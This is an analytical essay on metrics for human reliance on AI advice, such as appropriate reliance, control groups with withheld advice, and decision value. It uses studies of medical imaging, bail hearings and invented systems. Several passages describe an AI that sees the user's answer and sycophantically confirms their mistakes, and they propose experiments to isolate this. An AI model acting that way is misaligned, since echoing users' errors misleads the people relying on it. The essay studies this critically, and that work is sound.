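Campagner and colleagues noticed that some unsure doctors in an X-ray study dropped correct answers after the AI agreed with them. They suggest telling such users how unlikely it is that they and the AI are both wrong when they agree. That seems reasonable for the X-rays, where 4% of the agreed answers were wrong. In their study of heart recordings, 27% were wrong, so the same reassurance would have been misleading.

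### Changes in confidence

Counting treats every confirmed error alike. But a doctor who becomes surer of a missed fracture after the AI also misses it is in a different position from one who starts to have doubts. Campagner and colleagues try to capture this by asking people to rate their confidence before and after the advice. They count a correct confirmed answer (111) as a success only if confidence rises, and a confirmed error (000) as a success only if confidence falls:

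appropriate reliance = (011 + 101 + 001 + 111 with rising confidence + 000 with falling confidence) ÷ all cases

This is a share of cases, whereas Schemmer and colleagues gave the same name to a yes-or-no test. A footnote in the paper prints 011 twice and omits 001. That must be a misprint, because the main text counts 001 as a success and *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) includes it in its version of the formula.

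The formula requires confidence ratings, which the invented data don't yet include. Suppose that after the AI confirms an answer, right or wrong, confidence rises in 60% of cases, stays the same in 30% and falls in 10%.

| Successes per 1,000 cases (invented data) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 011 | 180 | 96 |
| 101 | 105 | 7 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 with rising confidence | 270 | 354 |
| 000 with falling confidence | 10 | 24 |
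| **Appropriate reliance** | **0.565** | **0.481** |

Patterns 011, 101, 001 and 111 together make up all the correct final decisions. The formula can therefore be rewritten as

appropriate reliance = final accuracy − share of 111 without rising confidence + share of 000 with falling confidence

For A, this is 0.735 − 0.180 + 0.010 = 0.565. So the score is final accuracy, minus the share of correct decisions where people didn't become more confident, plus the share of wrong decisions where they became less confident.

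Both adjustments can go wrong. A person who is fully confident in a correct answer can't become more confident, so she can't score when the AI confirms it. If A's users had started at the top of the scale in 150 of the 270 successful 111 cases, their score would have dropped from 0.565 to 0.415, even if their decisions stayed the same. This is probably more common with coarse scales, since people reach the top sooner.

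The second adjustment is harder to defend. If B's users became slightly less confident in all 240 of their confirmed errors, their score would rise from 0.481 to 0.697, well above A's, but they would still get only 693 cases right. If they also accepted every correction, resisted all wrong advice and became more confident whenever the AI confirmed a correct answer, they would score a perfect 1 with 760 correct answers and 240 confirmed errors.

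A drop in confidence can still be useful, because a doctor who begins to doubt a diagnosis may order another scan or ask a colleague. But the drop helps only if she acts on her doubt, and the formula gives full credit for a drop of one point on the scale.

It would be more informative to keep confidence out of the total and report one figure separately:

false reassurance = confirmed errors with rising confidence ÷ all confirmed errors

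With the invented ratings, this is 60% for both systems, or 60 cases for A and 144 for B. The percentage describes how people react when the AI repeats their mistake, while the number of cases also depends on how often the AI repeats one. The percentage can be high without people being careless, because they can't see which of the AI's confirmations are wrong. With either system, an answer is more likely to be right once the AI has agreed with it, so becoming more confident is sensible on average, even though it makes confirmed errors harder to catch.

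### What the scores showed in four medical studies

Campagner and colleagues also want to know whether people rely on advice more appropriately than they would by chance. They calculate

appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − appropriate reliance) ÷ (1 − appropriate reliance expected by chance)

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level, and a negative score is worse than chance. The chance level assumes that the person and the AI decide independently and that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall.

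They applied both measures to four experiments in which clinicians judged first. The paper reports 330 clinicians, although the groups it describes add up to 314. The last row of the table shows the scores Cabitza and colleagues report for the same experiments, with the endoscopy study split into three tasks.

| | Endoscopy videos | Spinal X-rays | Heart recordings (ECGs) | Knee MRI scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
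| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Cases | up to 90 | 12 | 20 | 120 |
| Accuracy of the AI | 80% | 78% | 70% | 80% |
| Final decisions matching the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Error rate in agreement | 11% | 4% | 27% | 9% |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.04 | −0.59 |
| Appropriate reliance (Cabitza and colleagues) | 0.26 to 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

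The endoscopy study is by far the largest, and its published figures allow a rough estimate of the simpler rates. Final decisions matched the AI's in 81% of cases, and 11% of those matching decisions were wrong, or about 9% of all decisions. In about 2% of all decisions, clinicians had switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, so confirmed errors made up the other 7% or so.

About 22% of first judgments were wrong, calculated from the paper's odds ratios. On that estimate, the AI repeated about a third of the clinicians' mistakes, and the clinicians corrected about a quarter of their mistakes. These figures are approximate because the published results are rounded and one of the three tasks required a severity score instead of a yes or no.

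The MRI study has by far the lowest scores. Campagner and colleagues conclude that the radiologists overlooked correct advice too often, and recommend making them more aware of what the technology can do. The radiologists did reject most of the corrections they were offered, as their high self-anchoring score showed, but that isn't the main reason for their low appropriate reliance.

The radiologists' first judgments were right 79% of the time and their final decisions about 80%. The rewritten formula starts from that 80%, but the score is only 0.28, so at least 52% of all their decisions must have been correct answers that the AI confirmed without raising the radiologists' confidence. Some of them may have been sure already.

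The chance model makes this look worse because it assumes that confidence either rises or falls, and so expects half of the cases where people keep a confirmed answer to count as successes. But on the study's six-point scale, people could also give the same rating twice. The radiologists kept a confirmed answer in about 68% of cases, so even if their whole score of 0.28 had come from those cases, only 41% of them would have been successes.

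Suppose, as an extreme case, that one of A's users ignores the AI and never changes an answer or a confidence rating. Her only successes are the 15% of cases in which she is right and the AI is wrong, so her appropriate reliance is 0.15. The published scores imply chance levels between 0.50 and 0.56. Even at 0.50, her appropriate influence would be 1 − 0.85 ÷ 0.50 = −0.70. The chance model is meant to represent an AI with no influence, so a user who ignores the AI should score about 0.

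The same assumption may explain why the two papers disagree. Their scores are close for the MRI scans and fairly close for the X-rays, but for the ECGs one paper reports 0.52 and the other 0.17. Neither paper explains the difference. In describing their statistical analysis, Campagner and colleagues name only the MRI and X-ray studies as having confidence ratings.

In the ECG study, clinicians kept a confirmed answer in about 69% of cases (the 79% in which their final answer matched the AI's, minus the 10% in which they switched to its answer). Counting half of these cases as successes, without using any ratings, would add about 0.35 to the score, which is the size of the gap.

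The endoscopy figures fit this explanation too. Patterns 011, 101 and 001 seem to account for about 14% of cases, and clinicians kept a confirmed answer in another 74%. Adding half of that 74% to the 14% gives 51%, which matches the reported score of 0.51. Campagner and colleagues also report 0.51 for specialists, trainees, high performers and low performers. If the explanation is right, at least two thirds of the ECG and endoscopy scores come from an assumption about confidence.

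Cabitza and colleagues propose a grading scale for appropriate reliance and want regulators to use reliance measures when approving medical AI. On that scale, 0.52 is "very good" and 0.17 is "insufficient", so a regulator would give the ECG study one grade or the other depending on which paper they read. Scores of 0.6 or higher are "excellent". B's users would score 0.693 if they became more confident every time the AI agreed with them, including in all 240 confirmed errors.

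The X-ray study produced a misleading ranking. After seeing the advice, its less confident doctors became less accurate overall and its more confident doctors became more accurate, yet the less confident group had the higher appropriate reliance, at 0.53 against 0.43. Campagner and colleagues attribute this to cases where the doctor dropped a correct answer that the AI had confirmed (110). The formula treats these new mistakes the same as correct answers that doctors keep with unchanged confidence, giving no credit for either.

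The difference between the two groups could also be due to chance. Seven doctors judging 12 images make only 84 decisions. Even if those decisions are independent, a score near 0.5 has a margin of error of about ±0.11. The paper reports intervals of about ±0.01 for even smaller groups, which is far too narrow.

### More than two possible answers

When there are three or more possible answers, the user and the AI can give different wrong answers. If a doctor mistakes pneumonia for heart failure and the AI suggests a tumour, both are wrong, but the disagreement is a sign that she may have made a mistake.

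A variation on system A shows how the two kinds of error affect the measures. Suppose the task has five possible answers and everything else in A's data stays the same, including the 100 cases where the user and the AI are both wrong. In one version, the AI repeats the user's error in all 100 cases and the users keep their answers. In the other, the AI's wrong answer always differs from the user's, and 50 users keep their own answer, 40 switch to the AI's, and 10 reconsider and find the right one.

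| Measure (invented data) | AI repeats the user's error | AI makes a different error |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation rate | 25% | 0% |
| Overall correction rate | 45% | 47.5% |
| Error rate in agreement | 18.7% | 11.9% |
| Switch fraction | 50% | 48.2% |
| RAIR | 60% | 60% |
| RSR | 70% | 70% |
| Final accuracy | 73.5% | 74.5% |

RAIR and RSR leave out all 100 cases in both versions. The switch fraction includes them only if the AI makes a different error. It then falls slightly, because users switch to the AI's answer in 40% of these cases, compared with 50% of the other conflicts.

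The error rate in agreement drops by more than a third, which makes the second AI look much safer than it is. It drops mainly because the 50 users who keep their own wrong answers no longer match the AI, so their mistakes are no longer counted. The overall correction rate is more reliable here because it divides by all 400 wrong first judgments in both versions, and it rises only because ten more people found the right answer.

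The earlier shortcut for the overall correction rate no longer works, since an AI that avoids repeating a mistake may still not correct it. The wrong first judgments now fall into three groups:

overall correction rate = (share where the AI is right × RAIR) + (share where it repeats the error × share of those corrected) + (share where it makes a different error × share of those corrected)

In the second version, this is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.475.

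The pattern codes alone can't separate the last two groups. Casolin and colleagues asked people to name bird species, but calculated accuracy and reliance using only whether each answer was right. Calculated that way, the confirmation rate in the invented example would be 25% in both versions.

Appropriate reliance has the same problem. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues used it in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), an experiment in which 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone and rated their confidence on a four-point scale from "not at all confident" to "totally confident". They then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could revise both their answer and their rating. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles.

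The formula counts a case as a success if the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong and the person's confidence falls. A footnote describes these as cases where the person and the AI agree, but with five possible answers, both can be wrong and still disagree. If each picked one of the four wrong answers at random, they would agree only a quarter of the time. Someone could even switch from her own wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer, become slightly less confident, and be scored as successfully distrusting the advice she had just followed.

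Appropriate reliance was 0.47 when the AI's stated confidence matched its performance (high when right, low when wrong) and 0.25 when the confidence labels were reversed. Fregosi and colleagues conclude that well-matched confidence labels help people judge advice. Their accuracy results support this, since accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with matching labels and by 2 after advice with reversed labels.

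The reliance scores are harder to interpret because the labels may have changed people's confidence ratings directly. Matching labels always marked wrong advice as low-confidence. If this made participants less confident in their own wrong answers, the score would rise even when they kept those answers. Reversed labels marked wrong advice as high-confidence, which could have had the opposite effect.

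When answers are numbers, researchers must decide how close the AI's answer must be to a wrong first estimate to count as repeating it. Suppose a tissue sample contains 60% tumour cells, the pathologist estimates 40% and the AI estimates 48%. With a limit of 15 percentage points, as in one of Rosbach and colleagues' analyses, the AI counts as confirming her mistake. With a limit of 5 points, it counts as contradicting her, and following it would move her closer to the truth. Researchers should therefore report the limit with any confirmation rate for numerical answers, and preferably also the rates for a stricter and a looser limit.

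## Estimating the effect against people who had no AI

System A's users start with 60% of their answers right and finish with 73.5%, but the advice may not have caused the whole gain. Users also looked at the case again when they read the advice, and people sometimes find their own mistakes on a second look. The first judgment is therefore a poor baseline. In the endoscopy study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, for example, clinicians diagnosed a short video and then watched it again with the AI's arrows and circles on it. The second viewing could have helped them even without those marks.

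Campagner and colleagues nevertheless treat first judgments as decisions made without AI. Two of their measures compare performance before and after the advice:

AI decision impact = (accuracy after ÷ error rate after) ÷ (accuracy before ÷ error rate before)

number needed of decisions = 1 ÷ (error rate before − error rate after)

The first is an odds ratio, so a value above 1 means that people improved. The second is the number of decisions people make with the AI for each mistake it prevents. The formula here calculates that number directly, whereas Campagner and colleagues estimate it from a standardised effect size. A's values are 1.85 and 7.4, and B's are 1.50 and 10.8.

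### A control group that looks twice

Suppose a third group of users also makes 1,000 decisions and gets 600 right at first, then reconsiders every case without advice. They correct 30% of their 400 wrong judgments (120) and change 5% of their 600 right ones to wrong answers (30). The no-AI baseline is therefore 690 correct answers, or 69.0%.

Measured against the control group's final accuracy, A's gain falls from 13.5 percentage points to 4.5, and B's falls from 9.3 to 0.3. Replacing the "before" figures in the two formulas with that accuracy lowers AI decision impact to 1.25 for A and 1.01 for B. By the same measure, A prevents one mistake in every 22 decisions and B one in every 333.

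B's users correct 24% of their mistakes overall, compared with 30% in the control group, which had no AI. The two groups end up equally accurate only because B's users change fewer right answers to wrong ones, 3 instead of 30.

Some indirect evidence suggests that testing the same people with and without AI exaggerates its benefit. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. The gain was 0.74 in experiments that tested the same people both ways and 0.52 in experiments that compared separate groups.

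Second looks and practice could explain that difference, but so could other factors, such as different tasks in the two kinds of experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in favour of experiments where the AI helped, so the true average gain may be smaller than 0.64.

### Withheld advice

Comparing final accuracy with the control group's gives the total effect of the advice, but doesn't show which cases it helped or harmed. To find that out, a researcher also needs to know what the AI would have told the people in the control group. She can get this with a small change to the usual procedure:

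1. Each person judges a case and records an answer.
2. The AI produces its advice. If it normally sees the user's answer, it receives that answer here too.
3. The software picks at random whether to show the advice or only log it.
4. The person looks at the case again and makes a final decision.

Withheld advice is advice that the software logs but doesn't show. Suppose two doctors both miss a fracture and the AI agrees with both of them, but only one doctor, chosen at random, sees its answer. Across many such pairs, any systematic difference between those who saw the advice and those who didn't in how often they find the fracture on the second look must come from seeing the AI agree.

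This works because the first judgment and the advice both exist before the random assignment. Sorting cases by something that happens afterwards, such as whether the person changed her mind, would not work, because people who change their minds after seeing advice may differ from those who change their minds without it.

The AI has to generate the withheld advice from each control user's own answer. If a researcher instead stored one AI answer per X-ray, they would misclassify many of the control cases for system B, because B's advice depends on the user's answer.

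Over a long series of cases, the treatment may also start to affect people's first judgments. In von Felten and colleagues' experiment, people who used the dengue-heavy tool began to choose dengue more often before seeing the advice. People who expect advice may also put less effort into their first answer. Researchers can avoid both problems by collecting all the first judgments before showing any advice. But people may then have forgotten the early cases by the time they return to them, which makes their second judgments closer to fresh ones.

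### Four parts of the effect

For each of the four kinds of case, the researcher subtracts the number of correct final decisions in the control group from the number in the group that saw the advice. The total effect is the sum of these four differences. The table is based for now on the assumption that control users correct 30% of wrong judgments and change 5% of right ones to wrong ones, whatever the withheld advice was.

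| First judgment and advice (invented data, per 1,000) | A: correct with advice | A: correct in control | A: effect | B: correct with advice | B: correct in control | B: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, contradicted | 180 | 90 | +90 | 96 | 48 | +48 |
| Wrong, confirmed | 0 | 30 | −30 | 0 | 72 | −72 |
| Right, confirmed | 450 | 427.5 | +22.5 | 590 | 560.5 | +29.5 |
| Right, contradicted | 105 | 142.5 | −37.5 | 7 | 9.5 | −2.5 |
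| **Total** | **735** | **690** | **+45** | **693** | **690** | **+3** |

The second row shows that B's agreement caused about 72 of its users' 240 confirmed errors. The users would have made the other 168 anyway. Pattern counts couldn't separate these two groups. The first row shows that A's users would have made half of their 180 corrections without A.

If we leave out the confirmed wrong judgments, each system gains 75 correct answers. So the whole difference between them, 42 answers per 1,000, comes from the cases that RAIR and RSR leave out.

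The match at 75 depends on the control group's 30% correction rate. If control users corrected only 10% of their mistakes, A would still finish 42 answers ahead of B, but confirmed wrong judgments would account for just 14 of the 42. An AI that agrees with people's mistakes does more harm when those people are better at finding mistakes on their own.

The assumption of equal revision rates probably fails in practice. When an AI that never sees the user's answer makes the same mistake as the user, the case is often a hard one, and a second look is less likely to help. The researcher can use the withheld advice to measure the two rates separately. Suppose the control users correct 15% of the mistakes that A would have repeated and 35% of the others. They still correct 120 in total, so A's overall gain is still 45. But A's users lose only 15 correct answers through confirmation and gain 75,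 not 90, through contradiction.

The four parts can also reveal effects that cancel out. A trial that compared only final accuracy would show almost no effect from B, and it would need about 180,000 independent decisions in each group to bring the margin of error down to B's gain of 0.3 points. The harm in B's confirmed cases would be obvious with 1,000 decisions, because people correct none of the 240 mistakes after seeing B agree, compared with 72 of 240 without seeing it.

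### Bail hearings with and without a recommendation

A field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the effect of withholding advice on real court decisions. At a first hearing after an arrest, a judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the person go without a deposit. A risk assessment uses nine factors covering age and criminal history to score how likely the person is to miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then combines the scores with other information, such as local resources, to recommend bail or a bond.

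*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from this experiment. The researchers had the recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it in only about half, chosen at random.

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 cases where the judge hadn't seen it, and in 75.5% of the 948 where the judge had. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, and most of the agreement would have occurred without it.

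Determining whether the extra agreement improved decisions was harder, because if the judge demands bail, nobody can observe whether the person would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues solve this by relying on random assignment, which makes the two groups of arrestees alike on average.

Suppose that 750 of every 1,000 people arrested would commit no crime after release on a bond (an invented number). If the judge releases 600 of those 750 without the recommendation and 620 with it, unnecessary bail falls by 20 cases, from 150 to 130. The researchers can't observe the 750, but they can count the 600 and the 620, so they can estimate the change in the judge's error rate without knowing the error rate itself.

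They found no significant change in the judge's errors for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes, and they describe the estimates as relatively precise. They present these interim results as an illustration of the method.

The researchers also looked separately at cases where the software recommended bail and cases where it recommended a bond. They used the cases where the recommendation was withheld from the judge to estimate how often the judge would have departed from it anyway. After allowing for that, they found no clear sign that the judge had become better at overruling the software when it was wrong.

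The experiment didn't record a first judgment for each hearing, so it can't show how often the recommendation confirmed a mistake the judge was about to make. Because the software never received the judge's opinion, it couldn't be sycophantic.

Randomising by case lets researchers compare the same judge's decisions with and without advice. But a judge who sees the recommendation at half of the hearings may start to decide the other half as the software would recommend, which would hide part of its effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume there is no such influence from earlier hearings on later ones. They used only each person's first arrest to make this assumption more plausible, but a judge can still learn from other defendants' hearings. Randomising by judge would avoid this problem but would need many more judges.

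### Estimating acceptance from a control group

Researchers can also use a control group to estimate how often people accept advice when nobody recorded a first judgment. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, did this for four of their ten data sets, in which one group judged cases alone and another group judged them with advice. For each case, they calculated

inferred acceptance = (share agreeing with the AI in the advice group − share agreeing in the control group) ÷ share disagreeing in the control group

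If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI about an X-ray, and 30% of the group that saw its advice disagree, the inferred acceptance rate is 10 ÷ 40 = 25%. Berger and colleagues average these rates separately for correct and wrong advice, as substitutes for RAIR and 100% minus RSR respectively.

For A's correct advice, the formula gives 60% if the control group answers once, which matches the true RAIR. If the control group takes a second look, it gives 48%, because some people correct their own initial mistakes without advice. Researchers should therefore check whether the control group had a second look before comparing inferred acceptance with RAIR.

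The formula also requires the AI to give everyone the same advice on a case. B doesn't, so a researcher would need to generate B's advice for each control user, without showing it to them, to know how many B would have contradicted.

Noise is a more practical problem. When people in the advice group agree with the AI less often than the control group does, the inferred acceptance rate is negative, and Berger and colleagues set it to zero. This can make advice look influential when everyone ignores it. Suppose five people in each group judge a case, each has a 50% chance of agreeing with the AI, and the advice has no effect. Setting negative rates to zero then gives an average inferred acceptance rate of about 19%. One of the data sets, on fake hotel reviews, had only five control-group judgments per review.

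Across all ten data sets, people accepted correct advice that conflicted with their own answer 34% of the time, and kept a right answer against wrong advice 80% of the time. These rates add up to 114%, slightly better than the 100% expected from switching at random, but people mostly kept their own answers.

Berger and colleagues used the data sets to test the hybrid confirmation tree, a way of avoiding the problem. A person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. In simulations using people's recorded answers, this method was more accurate in all ten data sets than giving people advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

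Applying the tree to system A shows why. If the second person is right in 60% of conflicts, the tree gets 720 of 1,000 cases right. A's users get 735 right, but they are unusually good at using advice. If they accepted 34% of corrections and resisted 80% of wrong advice, as the people in the data sets did, they would get 672 right.

The tree prevents sycophancy because the AI never sees anyone's answer. But it keeps every mistake that the first person and the AI share, since nobody looks at those cases again. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set. A fairer test would include a group with the same extra human work and no AI. Suppose invented users are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes. Having a third person break ties between the first two would then raise accuracy to 64.8%, so A would account for most but not all of the tree's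 gain.

### Separating sycophancy from shared mistakes

Researchers can use the control group to measure how much harm B's agreement does, but not to find out why B agrees so often. For that, they can add a third group whose AI is the same as B except that it doesn't receive the user's answer.

If this version still repeats 240 of the 400 wrong judgments, the reason is that the same cases are difficult for both B and its users. If it repeats only 100, as A does, the other 140 repetitions come from seeing the user's answer. If this version also matches A in every other respect, its users would finish with 735 correct answers, so showing the AI their answers would reduce the number they get right by 42 per 1,000.

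The researcher can log this version's advice for every case in all three groups without recruiting anyone else. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so she should ask each question several times and not count every change as sycophancy. The log would show how the advice changes, but she would need a group that sees the advice to learn how people respond to it. People might, for example, pay more attention to advice that discusses their own reasoning.

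Sharing the user's answer with the AI can sometimes help. For example, a doctor who explains why she suspects a fracture may mention a detail that the AI has missed. The third group lets researchers measure the net effect of sharing the answer, including any such benefit.

### Choosing the comparison

A second look without AI is the right baseline for only some questions. If a hospital's doctors normally read each X-ray once, introducing A would give them both advice and a second look, and would raise accuracy by 13.5 points. The hospital could get 9 of those points by asking doctors to look twice without AI.

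In other workplaces, people already use a search engine or ask a colleague when they are unsure. Suppose a group with a search engine finishes at 71.0%. Compared with that group, A would add 2.5 points and B would lose 1.7. People with AI and people with a search engine should have the same amount of time and earn the same reward for a right answer. Otherwise, the comparison may measure effort as well as the quality of the help.

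When an organisation could let the AI decide alone, the AI's accuracy is also a relevant baseline. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with an AI performed on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that shows how much the effect of having AI varies by task. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. On pictures of birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. These averages come from systems that researchers tested before mid-2023, so they are weak evidence of how large the gains or losses would be with current systems.

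Asking for a first judgment may change the result. Schemmer and colleagues suspected that people who commit to an answer are reluctant to switch. If so, a trial that asks for first judgments will underestimate how much people follow advice when a system shows it immediately, and will also underestimate the good and bad effects of following it.

A researcher can test whether asking for a first judgment changes the effect of advice by using four groups. Half of the participants judge first, and half of each set see advice. If advice has the same effect on final accuracy in both sets, asking for a first judgment probably did little harm. The researcher can't calculate the four-part breakdown for people who gave no first judgment, but can use their results to check whether the overall effect applies to the way people would really use the system.

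### Weighting cases and counting people

Researchers who include extra AI mistakes in an experiment, as Schemmer and colleagues did, must correct for this before estimating the effect on ordinary decisions. Using the rates in the four-part table, A's correct advice raises accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with the control group, and its wrong advice lowers it by 27. If A is wrong in half of the trial's cases, its users will finish 6 points behind the control group. But A is normally right 75% of the time, so its ordinary effect is

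0.75 × 15 − 0.25 × 27 = 4.5 points

The unweighted result would have made a helpful system look harmful.

Berger and colleagues' estimates allow a similar calculation. Their published differences, subtracted from each other, imply that advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when it was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so advice helped by about 3 points overall. If the AI had been right half the time, advice would have made almost no difference. Six of the ten data sets compare people with their own earlier answers, so some of the 3 points may come from considering the question a second time.

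For a system like B, the researcher should weight all four kinds of case, because its accuracy depends on what the user thinks. Reweighting also can't correct for any extra caution that people learn from a trial full of AI mistakes.

Recording first judgments also makes the estimate more precise. With 1,000 independent decisions in each group, the margin of error on A's gain of 4.5 points is about ±4.0 if the researcher compares only final accuracy. It falls to about ±3.1 if she compares the groups separately for people who started out right and people who started out wrong, because much of the variation in final answers comes from first judgments.

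But decisions are rarely independent. If 50 people each judge 20 cases, a few careless participants can affect many answers. Suppose that, after allowing for first judgments, two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The variance then grows by a factor of 2.9 (1 + 19 × 0.1) and the margin of error rises from ±3.1 to about ±5.3, so A's gain could easily be due to chance.

Cases cause the same problem, because an unusually hard X-ray affects everyone who reads it. Adding more people doesn't make up for having few cases if the aim is to predict performance on new cases. The statistical model should therefore allow for differences between people and between cases. Randomly choosing which cases each person sees with AI advice removes much of the variation between people from the comparison. But as with the bail hearings, what people learn from the advice may carry over to cases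 without it.

### Long conversations

A chatbot may give advice over many messages, but a researcher can still ask everyone to type an opening message, generate the AI's reply to each, and show the replies to only half the users. For the other half, that first reply is withheld advice in the usual sense. She can sort cases in both groups by whether the first reply agrees with the user.

The researcher can't log later replies for control users, because those replies depend on what the user writes back, and control users never see the first reply. Suppose the AI first agrees with a doctor that a wrist is healthy, then changes its answer when the doctor mentions swelling. The log for a similar doctor in the control group would contain only the first reply. The researcher can't tell whether this second doctor would have mentioned the swelling, so she can't compare the two as doctors whom the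 AI eventually contradicted.

The researcher can still compare final accuracy between everyone who had the conversation and everyone who didn't to estimate the effect of the whole conversation. She can also break this effect down by the person's first judgment and the AI's first reply. To study a later reply, she could let everyone chat up to that point, record their current answers and randomly withhold only the next reply. This would show the effect of one more reply on people who have already talked to the AI, but not the effect of the earlier messages.

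## From accuracy to the value of a decision

Compared with people who look twice without AI, system A's users get 4.5 more decisions right per 100 and system B's users get 0.3 more. Whether either gain is worth having depends on how much a right decision is worth and how long people spend on the advice. Net decision value takes both into account:

net decision value = average payoff with AI − average payoff without AI − cost of using the advice

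Payoffs can be in money, healthy years of life or any other unit, as long as the user's time is valued in the same unit. Suppose a right decision is worth 100 units more than a wrong one, and the time spent reading the advice is worth 1 unit. The net value per decision is then 0.045 × 100 − 1 = +3.5 for A and 0.003 × 100 − 1 = −0.7 for B. B's users would do better not to read its advice, although it makes them slightly more accurate.

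A's advice is worth reading if a right decision is worth at least 22 times as much as the time spent reading it, while for B the multiple must be above 333. These multiples equal the number of decisions each system takes to prevent one mistake. Given the earlier margin of error of about ±4 points on A's gain, the net value of A's advice could be anywhere from −0.5 to +7.5.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

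So far every mistake has cost the same. But a fracture that both the doctor and the AI miss may go untreated for longer than one that only the doctor misses. Suppose the stakes are twice as high in cases where the first judgment is wrong and the AI repeats it, whether or not the user sees the advice. The earlier four-part breakdown gives the change in right answers for each kind of case, so the only step is to count the confirmed wrong judgments twice:

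A: 90 − 2 × 30 + 22.5 − 37.5 = +15 per 1,000 decisions

B: 48 − 2 × 72 + 29.5 − 2.5 = −69 per 1,000 decisions

At 100 units each, this comes to +1.5 per decision for A and −6.9 for B, not counting the time spent reading. B results in a substantial loss despite a small gain in accuracy.

The calculation assumes that people behave the same way when more is at stake, which may not be true. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment that measured RAIR and RSR, people with more at stake gave up more correct answers to follow wrong advice, though this was only a trend. If higher stakes lowered RSR from 70% to 60%, A's users would lose another 15 right answers per 1,000, a third of their gain. B's users would lose only one, because B rarely contradicts a user who is right.

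Missed findings and false findings can also do different amounts of harm. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an umbrella. Going without one in the rain is a loss of 100 units, and carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50. If the chance of rain is 40%, the average loss is 40 units for leaving the umbrella at home and 30 for taking it, so taking it is the better decision even though it probably won't be needed.

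The pattern codes don't record which kind of mistake a person made, so a researcher has to count the two kinds separately. Suppose a missed fracture counts as a loss of 160 units and a false alarm as a loss of 40. The control group makes 310 mistakes per 1,000 decisions, 155 of each kind, and A's users make 265. The table shows three ways those 265 could be split between the two kinds.

| Invented data, per 1,000 decisions | Missed fractures | False fractures | Cost per decision | Gain from A before reading cost |
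|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 155 | 155 | 31.0 | |
| A's users, mostly false fractures | 105 | 160 | 23.2 | +7.8 |
| A's users, equal numbers | 132.5 | 132.5 | 26.5 | +4.5 |
| A's users, mostly missed fractures | 175 | 90 | 31.6 | −0.6 |

A's users are equally accurate in all three rows, but in the last one they would be better off without the AI.

Hospitals rarely know such costs exactly. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) recommends trying several plausible sets of payoffs and comparing the results. In the last row, A's users miss 20 more fractures than the control group and report 65 fewer false ones. Excluding the reading cost, A therefore helps if a missed fracture is less than 3.25 times as bad as a false one (65 ÷ 20). A hospital may be able to agree on whether the ratio is above or below 3.25 without agreeing on its exact value.

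### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Net decision value shows how much an AI helps, but not why it doesn't help more. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) look for the reason by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often the person and the AI are right on each kind of case and follows whichever has the higher expected payoff.

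One criticism of the usual definition of appropriate reliance is that it depends on hindsight. If an AI is right 92% of the time on some kind of X-ray, following its advice on those X-rays is sensible, but under that definition, doing so is a mistake whenever the AI turns out to be wrong.

To apply their method to system A, suppose its 450 conflict cases consist of 250 sharp X-rays and 200 blurred ones, and users can see which are blurred. A is right on 230 of the sharp X-rays and 70 of the blurred ones. A right decision is worth 100 units and a wrong one is worth nothing.

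1. The reliance level is the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. This is the switch fraction under another name, and it is 50% for A's users.
2. The rational baseline is the payoff from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better. A alone earns 75.0 units per decision and the users' first judgments earn 60.0, so the baseline is 75.0.
3. The rational benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's payoff. She follows A on every sharp X-ray and the user on every blurred one. She gets 230 + 130 conflict cases right, plus the 450 where the user and A are both right, and earns 81.0. Her reliance level of 56% (250 ÷ 450) is the appropriate one, so A's users slightly under-rely.
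4. The mis-reliant benchmark is what she would earn if she could follow A only as often as the real users do, in 225 conflicts. She would choose 225 of the sharp X-rays and earn 78.9.
5. The real users earn 73.5.

The users therefore fall 7.5 units short of the benchmark. Of these, 2.1 (81.0 − 78.9) are what Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, which comes from following A too rarely. The other 5.4 (78.9 − 73.5) are discrimination loss, which comes from following A in the wrong cases. Persuading these users to trust A more would address the smaller loss. They mostly need to learn that A is unreliable on blurred X-rays.

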